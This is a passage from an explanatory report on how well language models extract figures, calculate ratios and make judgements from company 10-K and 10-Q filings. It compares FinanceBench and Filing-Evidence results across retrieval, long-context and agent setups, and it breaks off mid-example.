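# How well language models answer questions about company financial filings: extraction, numerical reasoning and logical reasoning

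## What is in a company filing, and what kinds of question can be asked of it?

Companies whose shares trade on US stock exchanges must publish regular reports on their business and finances and file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. These reports are called filings. The annual report is known by its form name, 10-K, and the quarterly report by its form name, 10-Q. Investors, lenders and financial analysts read filings to find out what a company earns, owns and owes. Analysts now also put their questions to language models, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. The questions range from looking up a figure in one table to forming an opinion based on several.

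### The parts of a filing

SEC rules fix the order of topics in a 10-K, so a reader who knows one can find the same topics in another. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains the items. The company first describes its business, then lists its risk factors, generally in order of importance. Later, in management's discussion and analysis, executives explain in their own words what changed since the previous year. The financial statements, which an independent accountant audits, come next. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the report, but the SEC does not vouch for it. In tests, a correct answer is one that agrees with the certified report.

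Most questions with a numerical answer draw on one of three financial statements. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a year. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on a single day, and the cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out. Each labelled row in a statement is called a line item. In the notes that follow the statements, the company sets out its accounting rules and breaks down its totals, for example in segment tables that give sales by division and region. The notes are far longer than the statements. In 3M's *Form 10-K* for 2018, the main statements fill five pages (56 to 60) and the notes fill the next 67.

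A 10-Q covers similar topics in less detail, and companies file one after each of the first three quarters. The SEC has proposed letting them report half-yearly instead. Wharton faculty criticise this plan in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

These documents are long. *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues), a set of test questions about US-listed companies, uses filings of up to 250 pages. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the 84 filings behind the public part of that set average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, the short words and word pieces that a language model processes. The average includes quarterly reports and earnings announcements as well as 10-Ks.

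The prose has also become harder to read. *Lost in the fog* (Lesmy, Muchnik and Mugerman, 2025) measured the management's discussion section in nearly 200,000 10-Ks with the Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. That estimate rose by nearly a month each year for 26 years, or about two years in total. The index measures difficulty for people, but models probably have more trouble with the tables. Islam and colleagues noted in 2023 that many models handled tables worse than ordinary text unless they had extra training.

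### What makes the figures hard to read by machine

The number 1,577 on page 60 of 3M's filing means little on its own. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of where AI analysts get their numbers, identifies a reported figure by its company, concept (what the number measures), period and unit. If one of these is wrong, the result is still a real number from a real filing, but it is the answer to a different question.

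The unit of a figure may not be printed beside it. 3M prints the word "Millions" once, at the top of the statement, and the rows below give numbers without a unit. The income statement mixes two scales, because earnings per share appear in dollars at the foot of a table that is otherwise in millions. A company may also change units over time. Adobe's income statement is in thousands of dollars for fiscal 2016 and in millions for fiscal 2022.

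The period causes trouble because filings show several years side by side. The 2018 figure, 1,577, appears next to 1,373 for 2017 and 1,420 for 2016. Companies' fiscal years, the twelve months their accounts cover, also begin and end at different times. 3M's fiscal year matches the calendar year, while Amcor, a packaging company, ends its fiscal year on June 30. Islam and colleagues name a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so a year that ends in January 2023 is FY2023 even though eleven of its months fell in 2022. They had to make an exception for Johnson & Johnson, whose year ends in the first days of January.

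A filing may use a different name for the concept a question asks about. An analyst looking for 3M's "capital expenditure" has to find the row in the cash flow statement labeled "Purchases of property, plant and equipment (PP&E)". Two concepts can also be similar enough to confuse. *NumTrace* treats all debt due within a year and long-term debt due within a year as separate concepts. 3M combines its short-term borrowings and the maturing part of its long-term debt in one row, at $1,211 million, so someone who wants only the maturing long-term debt has to look in the notes.

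Near-identical tables add to the difficulty. Page 73 of 3M's 2018 filing has three tables of sales by segment and region, one for each year, with the same rows and columns. 3M's annual report for 2019 has its income statement on page 56 and its balance sheet on page 58, the same pages as in the 2018 filing, with 2018 now in the second column. In the report for 2017, the same tables are one page later. A search for "3M income statement 2018" can therefore return several pages that look right.

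Repeated figures do not always match. In 2018, 3M adopted a new accounting rule that moved some pension costs out of operating expenses, and it reclassified earlier years to fit. The 2018 filing therefore gives 2017 operating income, $7,692 million, under a different rule from the one used in the original 2017 report. A question about 3M's operating income in 2017 has two defensible answers.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested small models on reading single figures from filings. Most of the wrong values that passed an automatic check had the wrong scale or unit, or came from the wrong period or column.

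Companies supply the missing information in XBRL, a format of machine-readable tags. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) describes each XBRL fact as a number together with what it measures, its period, its unit and its rounding. A model that works from a PDF may never receive these tags. The SEC (2026) traces the XBRL requirement to 2009 rules and to 2018 amendments that phased in Inline XBRL. According to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*, this version puts the tags into the same document that people read.

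### Three kinds of question, with 3M as the example

Islam and colleagues divide the questions into three kinds. **Extraction** means finding and repeating something the company states in the filing. **Numerical reasoning** means calculating with figures from the filing or comparing them. **Logical reasoning** means making a judgement about the company that the filing supports but does not state. The rows below, all from 3M's 2018 filing, are enough to try each kind.

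| Line item ($ millions) | Where it stands | 2018 | 2017 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | Income statement, p. 56 | 32,765 | 31,657 | 30,109 |
| Net income including noncontrolling interest | Income statement, p. 56 | 5,363 | 4,869 | 5,058 |
| Property, plant and equipment, net | Balance sheet, p. 58 | 8,738 | 8,866 | – |
| Total assets | Balance sheet, p. 58 | 36,500 | 37,987 | – |
| Purchases of property, plant and equipment | Cash flow statement, p. 60 | (1,577) | (1,373) | (1,420) |

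Suppose an analyst asks for 3M's capital expenditure in fiscal 2018, the money it spent on buildings, machines and other long-lived equipment. The answer is $1,577 million. Finding it takes no arithmetic, but the model has to pick the cash flow statement, match "capital expenditure" to the row on purchases, take the first column, see that the figures are in millions, and know that the parentheses mean money going out, not a negative expenditure.

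Suppose the analyst now wants that figure as a share of revenue. The cash flow statement does not contain revenue, so the model needs the income statement too, where revenue goes by the name "Net sales":

1,577 ÷ 32,765 = 0.048, or 4.8%

Both figures are in millions, so a model that ignored the unit in both places would still get the ratio right. Using a figure from the wrong column would change the ratio, and the error might be hard to notice. Dividing capital expenditure for 2017 by sales for 2018, for example, gives a plausible 4.2%. A model could also get revenue wrong from the segment table on page 72. Sales for 3M's five segments, plus a small corporate item, add up to $35,433 million. This total includes $2,668 million of double counting, because 3M credits some sales to two segments, and a separate row subtracts it. A model that added up the segments and missed that row would get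 4.5%.

Some calculations need only one financial statement. For example, the 14.9% growth in capital expenditure from 2017 to 2018 is calculated from two neighbouring cells in one row. For many of their calculation questions, Islam and colleagues record whether one statement is enough. This is useful because each additional statement is another page to find.

Finally, suppose the analyst asks whether 3M is a capital-intensive business, one that needs a great deal of plant and equipment to produce its sales. The filing shows that capital expenditure was 4.8% of revenue, and that property, plant and equipment made up 23.9% of total assets (8,738 ÷ 36,500). Return on assets, the year's profit divided by total assets, was 14.7% (5,363 ÷ 36,500). But the filing doesn't give a threshold for capital intensity, so the analyst has to choose a standard, and the answer depends on that choice. 3M looks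 capital-intensive compared with Activision Blizzard, a video game maker that spent an average of 1.9% of its revenue on capital goods from 2017 to 2019, but it would not compared with an electric utility.

The public sample of 150 questions from Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* (2023) includes this question about 3M for fiscal 2022. The reference answer, which the test uses to mark models, is "No" and cites the same three ratios (5.1%, 20% and 12.4%). That answer is reasonable, though return on assets is an odd measure to cite, since both high profit margins and light use of equipment raise it. In the paper, Islam and colleagues concede that questions of this type are ambiguous because they don't specify what evidence should decide the answer. They accepted answers that differed from the reference answer if the reasoning was sound.

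The three kinds of question build on one another. Islam and colleagues note that reasoning questions always involve some extraction. In the 3M example, a reader must take two numbers from two pages before dividing them, and the judgement about capital intensity depends on the results of such divisions. In the public data, that question is labelled "Logical reasoning (based on numerical reasoning)".

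Other labels list several possible types. One question in the sample is what drove the change in 3M's operating margin in 2022, and its label gives three alternatives joined by "OR". To answer it, a model must calculate the change and then find the causes in management's discussion, which include litigation over earplugs and the cost of leaving Russia. Some judgements, such as which industry a company mainly operates in, need no arithmetic. So every question needs extraction, but logical reasoning does not always need numerical reasoning.

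Small error rates therefore add up. If a model reads each figure correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get both inputs of the expenditure ratio right about 90% of the time. It would get all five figures behind the three ratios in the judgement right only 77% of the time, before any mistake in the arithmetic or the verdict. These estimates are rough because real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that reads the wrong column once may well do so throughout. A wrong input also doesn't always change the verdict. With 4.2% in place of 4.8%, the answer about 3M would very likely still be "No".

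### How the model gets the filing, and how its answer can turn out

The same question can be easy or close to impossible depending on what the model is given. In a closed-book test, it gets only the question and has to rely on what it retained from training. At the other extreme, in the oracle setting, testers also give it the pages that contain the evidence, which for the expenditure ratio would be pages 56 and 60. Analysts have to find those pages themselves, and that is a large part of their work, but the oracle setting measures how well a model reads and calculates when it doesn't have to search.

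With retrieval, software cuts filings into passages, compares each passage with the question, and gives the model only the closest matches. The software may search a single filing or a shared collection of hundreds. Islam and colleagues tried both. The difference is large in principle, because a search of a shared collection may return 3M's cash flow statement for a neighbouring year instead of the one needed.

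The long-context approach skips the search and puts the whole filing into the prompt. In 2023, not every filing fit. Islam and colleagues tested two models this way, with limits of 100,000 and 128,000 tokens, and cut filings that were too long to the first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens.

The remaining arrangement is the agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools. In *Herculean* (2026), for instance, the model cannot open the filing. It can search for reported items by name, request an item's values with their periods and units, look up which items add up to which total, and submit an answer once. Unlike a model given a fixed set of passages, an agent that picks the wrong item can notice and try again before submitting.

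Comparing settings helps locate a fault. If a model answers 4.8% when given the two pages but fails when it has to retrieve them, it can do the division, and the failure probably comes from retrieval.

In every setting, Islam and colleagues grade each response as correct, wrong, or a refusal, in which the model says that it cannot answer. They allow very small rounding errors and harmless changes of unit, so they would accept "$1.577 billion" for 3M's capital expenditure. But they mark a response wrong if it reaches the right conclusion through figures that plainly contradict the evidence. For example, "No, 3M is not capital-intensive" would be wrong if the response put 3M's capital expenditure at half a percent of revenue.

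Islam and colleagues think a refusal is arguably better than a wrong answer, because a wrong answer may go straight into the analyst's spreadsheet. After a refusal, the analyst knows the figure is still missing, and some refusals explain where to look. But although a model that refused every question would never be wrong, it would also be useless.

Rejecting a question's premise is a separate case, because the correct answer can be that a measure does not apply to the company, with an explanation of why. Gross margin, for example, means little for a financial services company, and several questions in the public sample include a request to explain if a measure does not suit the company.

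## What did the first test of all three kinds find, and how do newer models do on it?

FinanceBench, the source of the 3M question, appeared in November 2023. Earlier collections of finance questions, such as FinQA and TAT-QA, dealt mainly with calculation. Islam and colleagues wanted the sort of questions that analysts ask, in a test where the model also has to find the evidence. They meant the questions to be straightforward, as a minimum standard, so a model that does well on them may still be unfit for an analyst's harder work.

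The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 companies, with answers from 361 filings released between 2015 and 2023. Each question comes with an answer, the passage that supports it and a page number. Every question is about a single company, so the set doesn't test comparisons between companies.

### Where the questions came from

The domain-relevant questions are a standard set of 25 that apply to almost any company, such as whether it paid a dividend in the past year or whether its operating margin has been steady. Annotators with a background in finance answered them for 37 companies, which gave 925 entries. Annotators also wrote 1,323 novel questions, each specific to one company and one filing. They were told to ask what an analyst would want to know and to avoid questions that need only a lookup.

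The other 7,983 questions, 78% of the set, came from templates, and Islam and colleagues call them metrics-generated. Two annotators copied up to 18 standard figures, such as revenue and net income, from the financial statements in each 10-K. A program then combined the figures into ratios and inserted company names and years into prewritten sentences. It varied the wording by choosing from 22 opening clauses and 14 endings. For example, one question is what percentage of revenue PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization (the yearly write-down of long-lived assets) made up in fiscal 2021.

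Five of the 20 annotators who joined the project left because of quality problems, and Islam and colleagues discarded the work of those five. A senior analyst checked roughly 10% to 20% of the remaining annotators' work each week.

Islam and colleagues then labelled the 8,908 domain-relevant and metrics-generated questions by the reasoning they require. Extraction accounts for 2,493 (28%), numerical reasoning for 5,897 (66%) and logical reasoning for 518 (6%). These shares poorly reflect what analysts ask, because 5,786 of the numerical questions came from the templates. The templates produce only questions about figures and ratios, so all 518 logical questions must be among the 925 domain-relevant ones, which are the standard analyst questions, and make up more than half of them.

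### What the models got right in 2023

Islam and colleagues used 150 questions: 50 domain-relevant (two for each of the 25 standard questions), 50 novel and 50 metrics-generated. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude2 and Meta's Llama2 in 16 combinations of model and setting, and marked the 2,400 responses by hand. The table shows the eight combinations in their main results. A document store is the indexed collection of passages that retrieval software searches.

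| Model | What it had to work with | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Question only (closed book) | 14 (9%) | 5 (3%) | 131 (87%) |
| Llama2 | One store for all filings | 29 (19%) | 104 (69%) | 17 (11%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | One store for all filings | 29 (19%) | 20 (13%) | 101 (67%) |
| Llama2 | One store per filing | 62 (41%) | 81 (54%) | 7 (5%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | One store per filing | 75 (50%) | 17 (11%) | 58 (39%) |
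| Claude2 | Whole filing (long context) | 114 (76%) | 32 (21%) | 4 (3%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole filing (long context) | 118 (79%) | 26 (17%) | 6 (4%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Evidence pages (oracle) | 128 (85%) | 22 (15%) | 0 (0%) |

The closed-book row lists 131 refusals because the paper's figure of 126 is an error. With 126, the responses add up to only 145 of 150, and the refusals don't match the paper's total of 324.

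The abstract leads with the finding that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of the questions, and Patronus AI still repeats that number on its page for the dataset. The number comes from the setting with one store for all filings, where 101 of GPT-4-Turbo's 121 failures were refusals and 20 were wrong answers. Llama2 got as many questions right in that setting but gave 104 wrong answers, so an analyst would be much worse off with it.

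Refusals also account for most of the difference between GPT-4-Turbo's middle and top scores. Of the questions it tried to answer, it got 82% right with one store per filing, 82% with the whole filing and 85% with the evidence pages. Better access to the filing mostly reduced refusals and barely changed accuracy on attempted questions. This comparison is rough, since the questions it attempted with a store may have been the easier ones. With the store for all filings, it got only 59% of attempted questions right, perhaps because passages from the wrong company or year looked like the right ones.

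Even when given the evidence pages, GPT-4-Turbo got about one question in seven wrong, and better retrieval can't fix those errors. The 14 correct closed-book answers show that a few questions can be answered without a filing. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that general knowledge is enough for many of the domain-relevant questions, such as which industry a company operates in.

The choice of questions raised the long-context scores somewhat. Islam and colleagues note that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the filings, so cutting off the end of the longest ones probably lowered the scores only a little.

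Those scores also depend on the order of the prompt. In the runs above, the question came after the filing. When Islam and colleagues put the same questions before the same filings, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 78% (the table's 79%, rounded down in their text) to 25%, and Claude2 fell from 76% to 37%. With only the evidence pages in the prompt, the order made little difference, and GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first (89% against 85%). Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of a question once tens of thousands of words followed it. A long-context score from 2023 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the order of the prompt, and it is unclear whether current models are still this sensitive to it.

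### Scores by question type are not scores by kind of reasoning

Islam and colleagues also chart their results by question type, dividing the questions into domain-relevant, novel and metrics-generated. These types are based on how someone wrote the question rather than what a model must do to answer it, so the chart doesn't compare extraction, numerical reasoning and logical reasoning.

The models usually did worst on metrics-generated questions, many of which need complex calculations and several passages, as Islam and colleagues point out. But with the whole filing in the prompt, these questions were GPT-4-Turbo's best group and Claude2's second best, which is evidence against calculation being the hardest of the three kinds. The arithmetic was no easier in that setting, so much of the difficulty in other settings probably came from retrieving the right tables. Islam and colleagues draw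 a similar conclusion.

The groups also mix different kinds of questions. Some metrics-generated questions need no calculation, like the one about 3M's capital expenditure. Islam and colleagues found on review that many of the novel questions were pure lookups, which the annotators were supposed to avoid. A high score on novel questions could therefore mean that a model reasons well, or only that it can find a sentence. With 50 questions in each group, small differences in score mean little.

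The public file gives a reasoning label for each of the 150 questions, so anyone with the marked answers could score them by kind. Islam and colleagues give no table of these scores in the paper or its appendix, and nobody else appears to have published one. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) splits its results by question origin and type of filing. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieval.) *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits some of its results by question origin.

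*Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a test about climate finance, does use the three labels. The best system, which combined Claude 3.5 with retrieval, correctly answered 69.7% of the numerical questions, 65.7% of the extraction questions and a smaller share of the logical reasoning questions. It probably did best on the numerical questions because the documents already contained the results of some of the calculations, so the model only had to find them and get the units right. Even when a question is properly labelled as numerical reasoning, then, a correct answer may not mean that the model calculated anything.

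### The same questions by level of difficulty

Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024) at Aitomatic, a company that builds AI systems for industry, came closest to a breakdown by kind of question. In *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, they sorted 141 of the 150 questions into seven levels, from retrieving one figure to judging a company's health and explaining a change. They left out the other nine because the source documents were missing or the links were broken.

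The paper gives scores only for two groups of questions, the three easier levels and the four harder ones. GPT-3.5 with ordinary retrieval answered 63% of the easier questions correctly and 18% of the harder ones. When the system instead worked in a loop, splitting a question into simpler lookups, searching for each and checking whether the results fitted together, it answered 91% of the easier questions and 69% of the harder ones correctly.

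One question asked for Verizon's quick ratio, which is cash plus money owed by customers, divided by bills due within a year. With ordinary retrieval, the system gave no ratio and reported that the passages did not contain the necessary figures. With the loop, it found all three figures and calculated (2,605 + 24,506) ÷ 50,171 = 0.54, so GPT-3.5 could evidently do the arithmetic once it had the inputs.

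Nguyen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples from the field. They trained on 100 of the questions and tested on the other 41. The score on harder questions rose from 16% to 35% when they fine-tuned the model that searches for passages, but stayed at 16% when they fine-tuned the model that writes the answers. A few answers could account for that difference, but the result fits the Verizon example.

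Later that year, members of the same team published scores for each level in *DANA* (Luong, Dinh and colleagues, 2024). They sorted all 150 questions by level and ran four systems ten times on each question. LlamaIndex searches once before answering. LangChain ReAct alternates between searching and reasoning. OpenAI Assistant is a hosted product whose design OpenAI has not disclosed. DANA, the team's own system, has access to a store of financial formulas, rules of thumb and step-by-step plans.

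| Level | Questions | LlamaIndex | LangChain ReAct | OpenAI Assistant | DANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one data point | 56 | 71% | 85% | 49% | 95% |
| Compare a few data points | 23 | 83% | 90% | 46% | 90% |
| Calculate a change over time | 9 | 78% | 69% | 36% | 93% |
| Calculate a complex metric | 43 | 31% | 88% | 40% | 100% |
| Calculate and judge | 10 | 14% | 60% | 14% | 94% |
| Explain what drove a change | 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
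| Other, unusually tricky | 7 | 43% | 37% | 46% | 89% |

Retrieving one data point corresponds roughly to extraction, the next three levels to numerical reasoning, and judging and explaining to logical reasoning. By this grouping, numerical reasoning isn't always harder than extraction. LlamaIndex did better at comparing figures than at retrieving one, and its score fell sharply only when a calculation needed several inputs. LangChain ReAct, which can search again, didn't show this drop and scored 88% on complex metrics.

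The system's score dropped to 60% when it also had to judge the result. This is the best evidence from the 150 questions that judgement adds its own difficulty, but that drop is based on only ten questions. When asked for a single data point, OpenAI Assistant found it only half the time, so its low scores on the harder levels may just be due to poor searching.

DANA's scores need more caution because the 100% on complex metrics came from a system with formulas and plans that people had written for it, and Luong and colleagues report no separate set of questions that its designers had not seen. Sorting questions into levels also involves judgement. The team counted 47 complex calculations among 141 questions in April and 43 among 150 in October, so it must have moved some to other levels.

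Luong and colleagues also measured how consistently a system was right or wrong on the same question. A question scores 100% if all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong, and 0% if they split evenly. LlamaIndex was 100% consistent on the seven tricky questions but only 43% accurate. It must have got the same three right and the same four wrong in every run, so asking again would not have exposed the errors.

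### Scores since 2025

Retrieval systems designed for filings had improved by 2025 but were still not reliable. *FinSage* (2025) reports that its system scored 57.1% on FinanceBench when people marked the answers and 49.7% when a language model did. Papers often use different marking methods, so small differences between their scores may not reflect differences between the models.

The 2026 scores range from 34% to 94%, largely because the settings differ. The table shows them beside GPT-4-Turbo's 2023 results.

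| Study | Model | What it had to work with | Score | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Evidence pages | 85% | By hand |
| *AgenticRAG* | GPT-5-mini | Evidence pages | 94.0% | Model judge and manual review |
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Retrieval from about 360 filings | 19% | By hand |
| *AgenticRAG* | GPT-5-mini | Agent, 84 filings | 92.0% | Model judge and manual review |
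| *AgenticRAG* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent, 84 filings | 91.8% | Model judge and manual review |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Agent, 366 filings | 73.2% | Model judge |
| Kobeissi and Langlais | Qwen-2.5-7B | Passages from the evidence pages, 50 metrics-generated questions only | 34% | Number matching |

The fairest comparison across the years uses the results where models were given the evidence pages, since that task hardly changed. GPT-4-Turbo got 22 of the 150 questions wrong in 2023, and GPT-5-mini got nine wrong in 2026. That leaves little room for progress on this test, especially as some of those nine may be mistakes in the answer key.

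The gain is much larger when the system has to find the evidence itself. GPT-4-Turbo failed on 121 questions with the store for all filings, while GPT-5-mini failed on 12 as an agent, only three more than when it was given the pages. The agent could take up to 15 steps to search the collection, look for words inside a filing and open long passages. This took about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The newer model can't fully explain the gain, because *AgenticRAG* also reports a score of just 24% for traditional retrieval.

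GPT-5.4's lower score is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues ran their agent five times on each of the 150 questions, and it averaged 73.2% (95% confidence interval 66.9% to 79.3%). The 19-point gap can't be due to chance in the choice of questions, since both studies used the same ones. Zhu and colleagues' collection was more than four times as large as the other study's, so their agent had many more similar filings to confuse. They also took its tools and instructions from a test on US Treasury documents and changed only the collection it searched.

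The marking may have been stricter too. The model judge received only the final answer and the reference answer, and it rejected any response that lacked an essential part. In 2023, an answer that differed from the reference could pass if it was well reasoned. The published results don't show how much each of these differences matters, so they don't establish that GPT-5.4 reads filings less well than GPT-5-mini.

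Zhu and colleagues also showed how much the software around a model can affect its score. They used several automatic methods to rewrite the agent's instructions and search rules, then tested the results on 45 questions that the methods had not used. GPT-5.4 scored 76.9% with the original set-up and between 67.1% and 78.2% with the rewritten ones. The rewritten set-up that did worst on this test had beaten the original on the 30 questions used to select it, scoring 84.4% against 81.1%.

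The 34% score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, shows that the progress of the best models does not extend to every model in use. Kobeissi and Langlais searched only the evidence pages for passages to give it, so the model did not have to find the right filing or page. Their marking was lenient in counting any number in the response within about 3% of one in the reference answer as a match, but it would fail a correct answer in billions if the reference was in millions. Some of the errors may therefore be differences of unit that a human marker would forgive.

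Turing, a company unconnected with the original study, runs a different benchmark for agents that is also called FinanceBench. Its results are not comparable with any of these because its tasks involve spreadsheets and deal documents as well as filings, and its scores are the share of automated checks passed.

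## How reliably do models read a single figure off the page?

A model can misread a figure even when it has the right page. The most detailed test of this is Filing-Evidence, a set of 1,000 questions that Nandula, an independent researcher, gave to ten models in 2026.

The questions come from 90 filings, the latest 10-K and 10-Q of 45 large US companies. Each question names a company, an item and a period. The model receives three pages in random order: the page with the answer, a page next to it and a page picked at random. Nandula took the answer key from the companies' XBRL tags, so no annotator had to copy figures by hand. For 125 of the questions, however, none of the three pages contains the figure, and the right response is "not found".

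All ten are open models, which anyone can download and run. They range in size from 7 to 21 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each fits on one consumer graphics card, so a firm could use it without sending documents to an outside provider. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, so the results below may not apply to them.

### How the checker works

The model has to return the figure, its scale (millions, for example), the page number and the line that contains the figure. A program then runs four checks:

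1. The answer has the required format, so software can read it.
2. The cited page is one of the three that the model received.
3. The quoted text appears word for word on that page, ignoring differences in spacing.
4. The figure appears in the quoted text.

The checker uses only the answer and the pages, so it would also work on a new filing without an answer key. Nandula scores the answers against the key afterwards. An answer counts as accurate only if it is right and passes all four checks.

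Wrong answers are most harmful when they pass every check, because the user has no warning not to trust them. Suppose a model gives 3M's capital expenditure for 2018 as $1,577 thousand, cites page 60 and quotes the row on purchases of property, plant and equipment. The page is right, the quotation is genuine and it contains the number, but the answer is too small by a factor of 1,000. The 2017 figure would also pass if the model gave it as the answer for 2018, because it is in the same row. The checks confirm that the model found real text, but not that it took account of the headings above the row, which give the units and years.

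### Accuracy of the ten models

Nandula ran each model in up to three setups. In the plain setup, the model answers once. With retry, if the answer fails a check, the model is told which one and answers once more. With reasoning, which only some of the models can do, the model works through the problem at length before answering. The table shows accuracy on the 875 questions that have an answer, and how many wrong answers to those questions passed every check.

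| Model | Accurate: plain | Accurate: retry | Accurate: reasoning | Wrong but passed: plain | Wrong but passed: retry | Wrong but passed: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 112 | 118 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% | 64 | 72 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 73.0% | 82.3% | 110 | 111 | 61 |
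| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 69.6% | – | 77 | 86 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 64.3% | – | 117 | 134 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 62.7% | – | 102 | 124 | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 60.8% | – | 151 | 167 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 105 | 105 | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 17.3% | – | 70 | 70 | – |

Size doesn't explain the models' ranking, since Qwen3.5-9B, with just under 10 billion parameters, beat gpt-oss-20b, which has twice as many. Release date doesn't fully explain it either, because OLMo-3-7B is more than a year newer than Llama-3.1-8B but did much worse.

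The reliability of answers that pass the quotation check also depends on the model. In the plain setup, about 5% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-9B were wrong, compared with about 23% of those from Phi-4, counting only questions with an answer on the pages.

The models were better at recognising that a figure was missing. They correctly answered "not found" on 78% to 100% of the 125 questions without an answer. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 got all 125 right, although it read fewer than half of the available figures correctly. Across the ten models, 73 invented answers to these questions passed the checks, in addition to the wrong answers in the table.

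### Where in the filing the figure stands

The questions fall into groups of 125, based on where the figure is and what makes it hard to read. For three of the groups, the combined score below is the average of the ten models' rounded scores.

| What the question asks for | Ten models together | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79.2% | 94% |
| Quarter or year to date in a 10-Q | about 72% | 96% |
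| Tables in the notes | about 67% | 88% |
| Main statements, earlier period | about 67% | 93% |
| Units and per-share items | 50.5% | 79% |
| Segments | 46.0% | 71% |
| Numbers in prose | 41.4% | 58% |

Even the best model had trouble reading figures outside the main financial statements, so a test that asks only for revenue and net income would overstate its reliability.

Segments are probably hard for models because each company defines its own. Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026), in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures*, explain that US rules require companies to report the divisions their managers use internally, so names and groupings vary between companies and over time. Some segments are also subdivided. Adobe divides its Digital Media segment into products such as Creative Cloud and Document Cloud, so a model has to distinguish the segment's total from its components.

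In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, Nair and Shraga (2026) tested how well older open models extract numbers from prose. They gave the models short passages from 10-Ks and asked for four items. Cash usually appears in a table, credit facilities (agreed borrowing from banks) in dense legal prose, and short-term debt and research spending in both. An answer counted as right only if the model correctly gave the amount, the year and whether the amount covers the whole company. The score, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the true figures it found.

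Both models scored lower on credit facilities, which are reported in prose, than on cash. Qwen-2.5 14B scored 28% on credit facilities and 83% on cash, while Llama-3.3 70B, a model five times as large, scored 42% and 72%. But Llama-3.3 70B scored higher on research spending (77%) than on cash, although research spending often appears in prose among misleading numbers, such as forecasts and percentages of sales. Prose alone therefore doesn't make a figure hard to extract, at least for a larger model.

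Warning a small model about such numbers can lower its score. When Nair and Shraga added instructions on what to ignore, Llama-3 8B's score on credit facilities fell from 35% to 19% because the model also discarded valid figures. The samples are small, with 47 passages for cash and 100 for each of the other items. One person wrote the answer key, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

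In a much larger test, Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor, and three colleagues asked a language model for 26 kinds of figure from 5,000 annual reports. When the model read the reports as web pages, it got 14.7% of the figures from the main statements wrong and 28.5% of those from the notes. With XBRL data, the error rates were 9.5% and 7.4%, so the notes were no longer harder. That suggests the main difficulty with notes is their layout, since the accounting concepts were the same in both formats. XBRL US, which promotes the format, published Markelevich's summary on its site.

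### Wrong units and wrong columns

Across the ten models in the plain setup, 944 wrong answers passed all of Nandula's checks. In 87% of these, the model found the right line but either gave the right digits with the wrong scale or unit (57%) or took the figure from another period or column (30%). The other 13% were figures for a different item. Nandula sorted the errors with fixed rules and did not do the planned manual check, so these shares are approximate.

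Scale errors are easy to make because the unit can be far from the figure. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured this distance in a long Indian financial document that uses both lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The unit was typically 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143 lines. If software splits such a document into passages, the model may receive a figure without its unit.

In Nandula's test, only 30 of the answerable questions had an answer page that didn't state the unit, and leaving them out lowers the share of scale errors from 57% to 54%. So in most cases of scale error, the unit was on the page and the model failed to apply it.

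Markelevich and colleagues found the same weakness. Scale errors affected 8.2% of answers when the model read plain text, 5.8% when it read web pages and 0.1% when it read XBRL. In *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026), Markelevich explains that XBRL gives amounts in full dollars, so the model doesn't have to look for a heading that states the scale. Lugo also reports that the model invented figures less than 2% of the time when it had the filing's data. Most of its wrong answers were real numbers that it had misread or taken from the wrong place.

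A question about Bank of America shows how a column error gets past the checker. It asks for the bank's net change in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) over the nine months to September 30, 2025. The line has four figures. Nandula doesn't reproduce the headings, but the filing is almost certainly the 10-Q for September 2026, which would give them this order:

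| $ millions | 3 months, 2026 | 3 months, 2025 | 9 months, 2026 | 9 months, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in derivatives | (1,496) | 636 | (2,874) | 3,145 |

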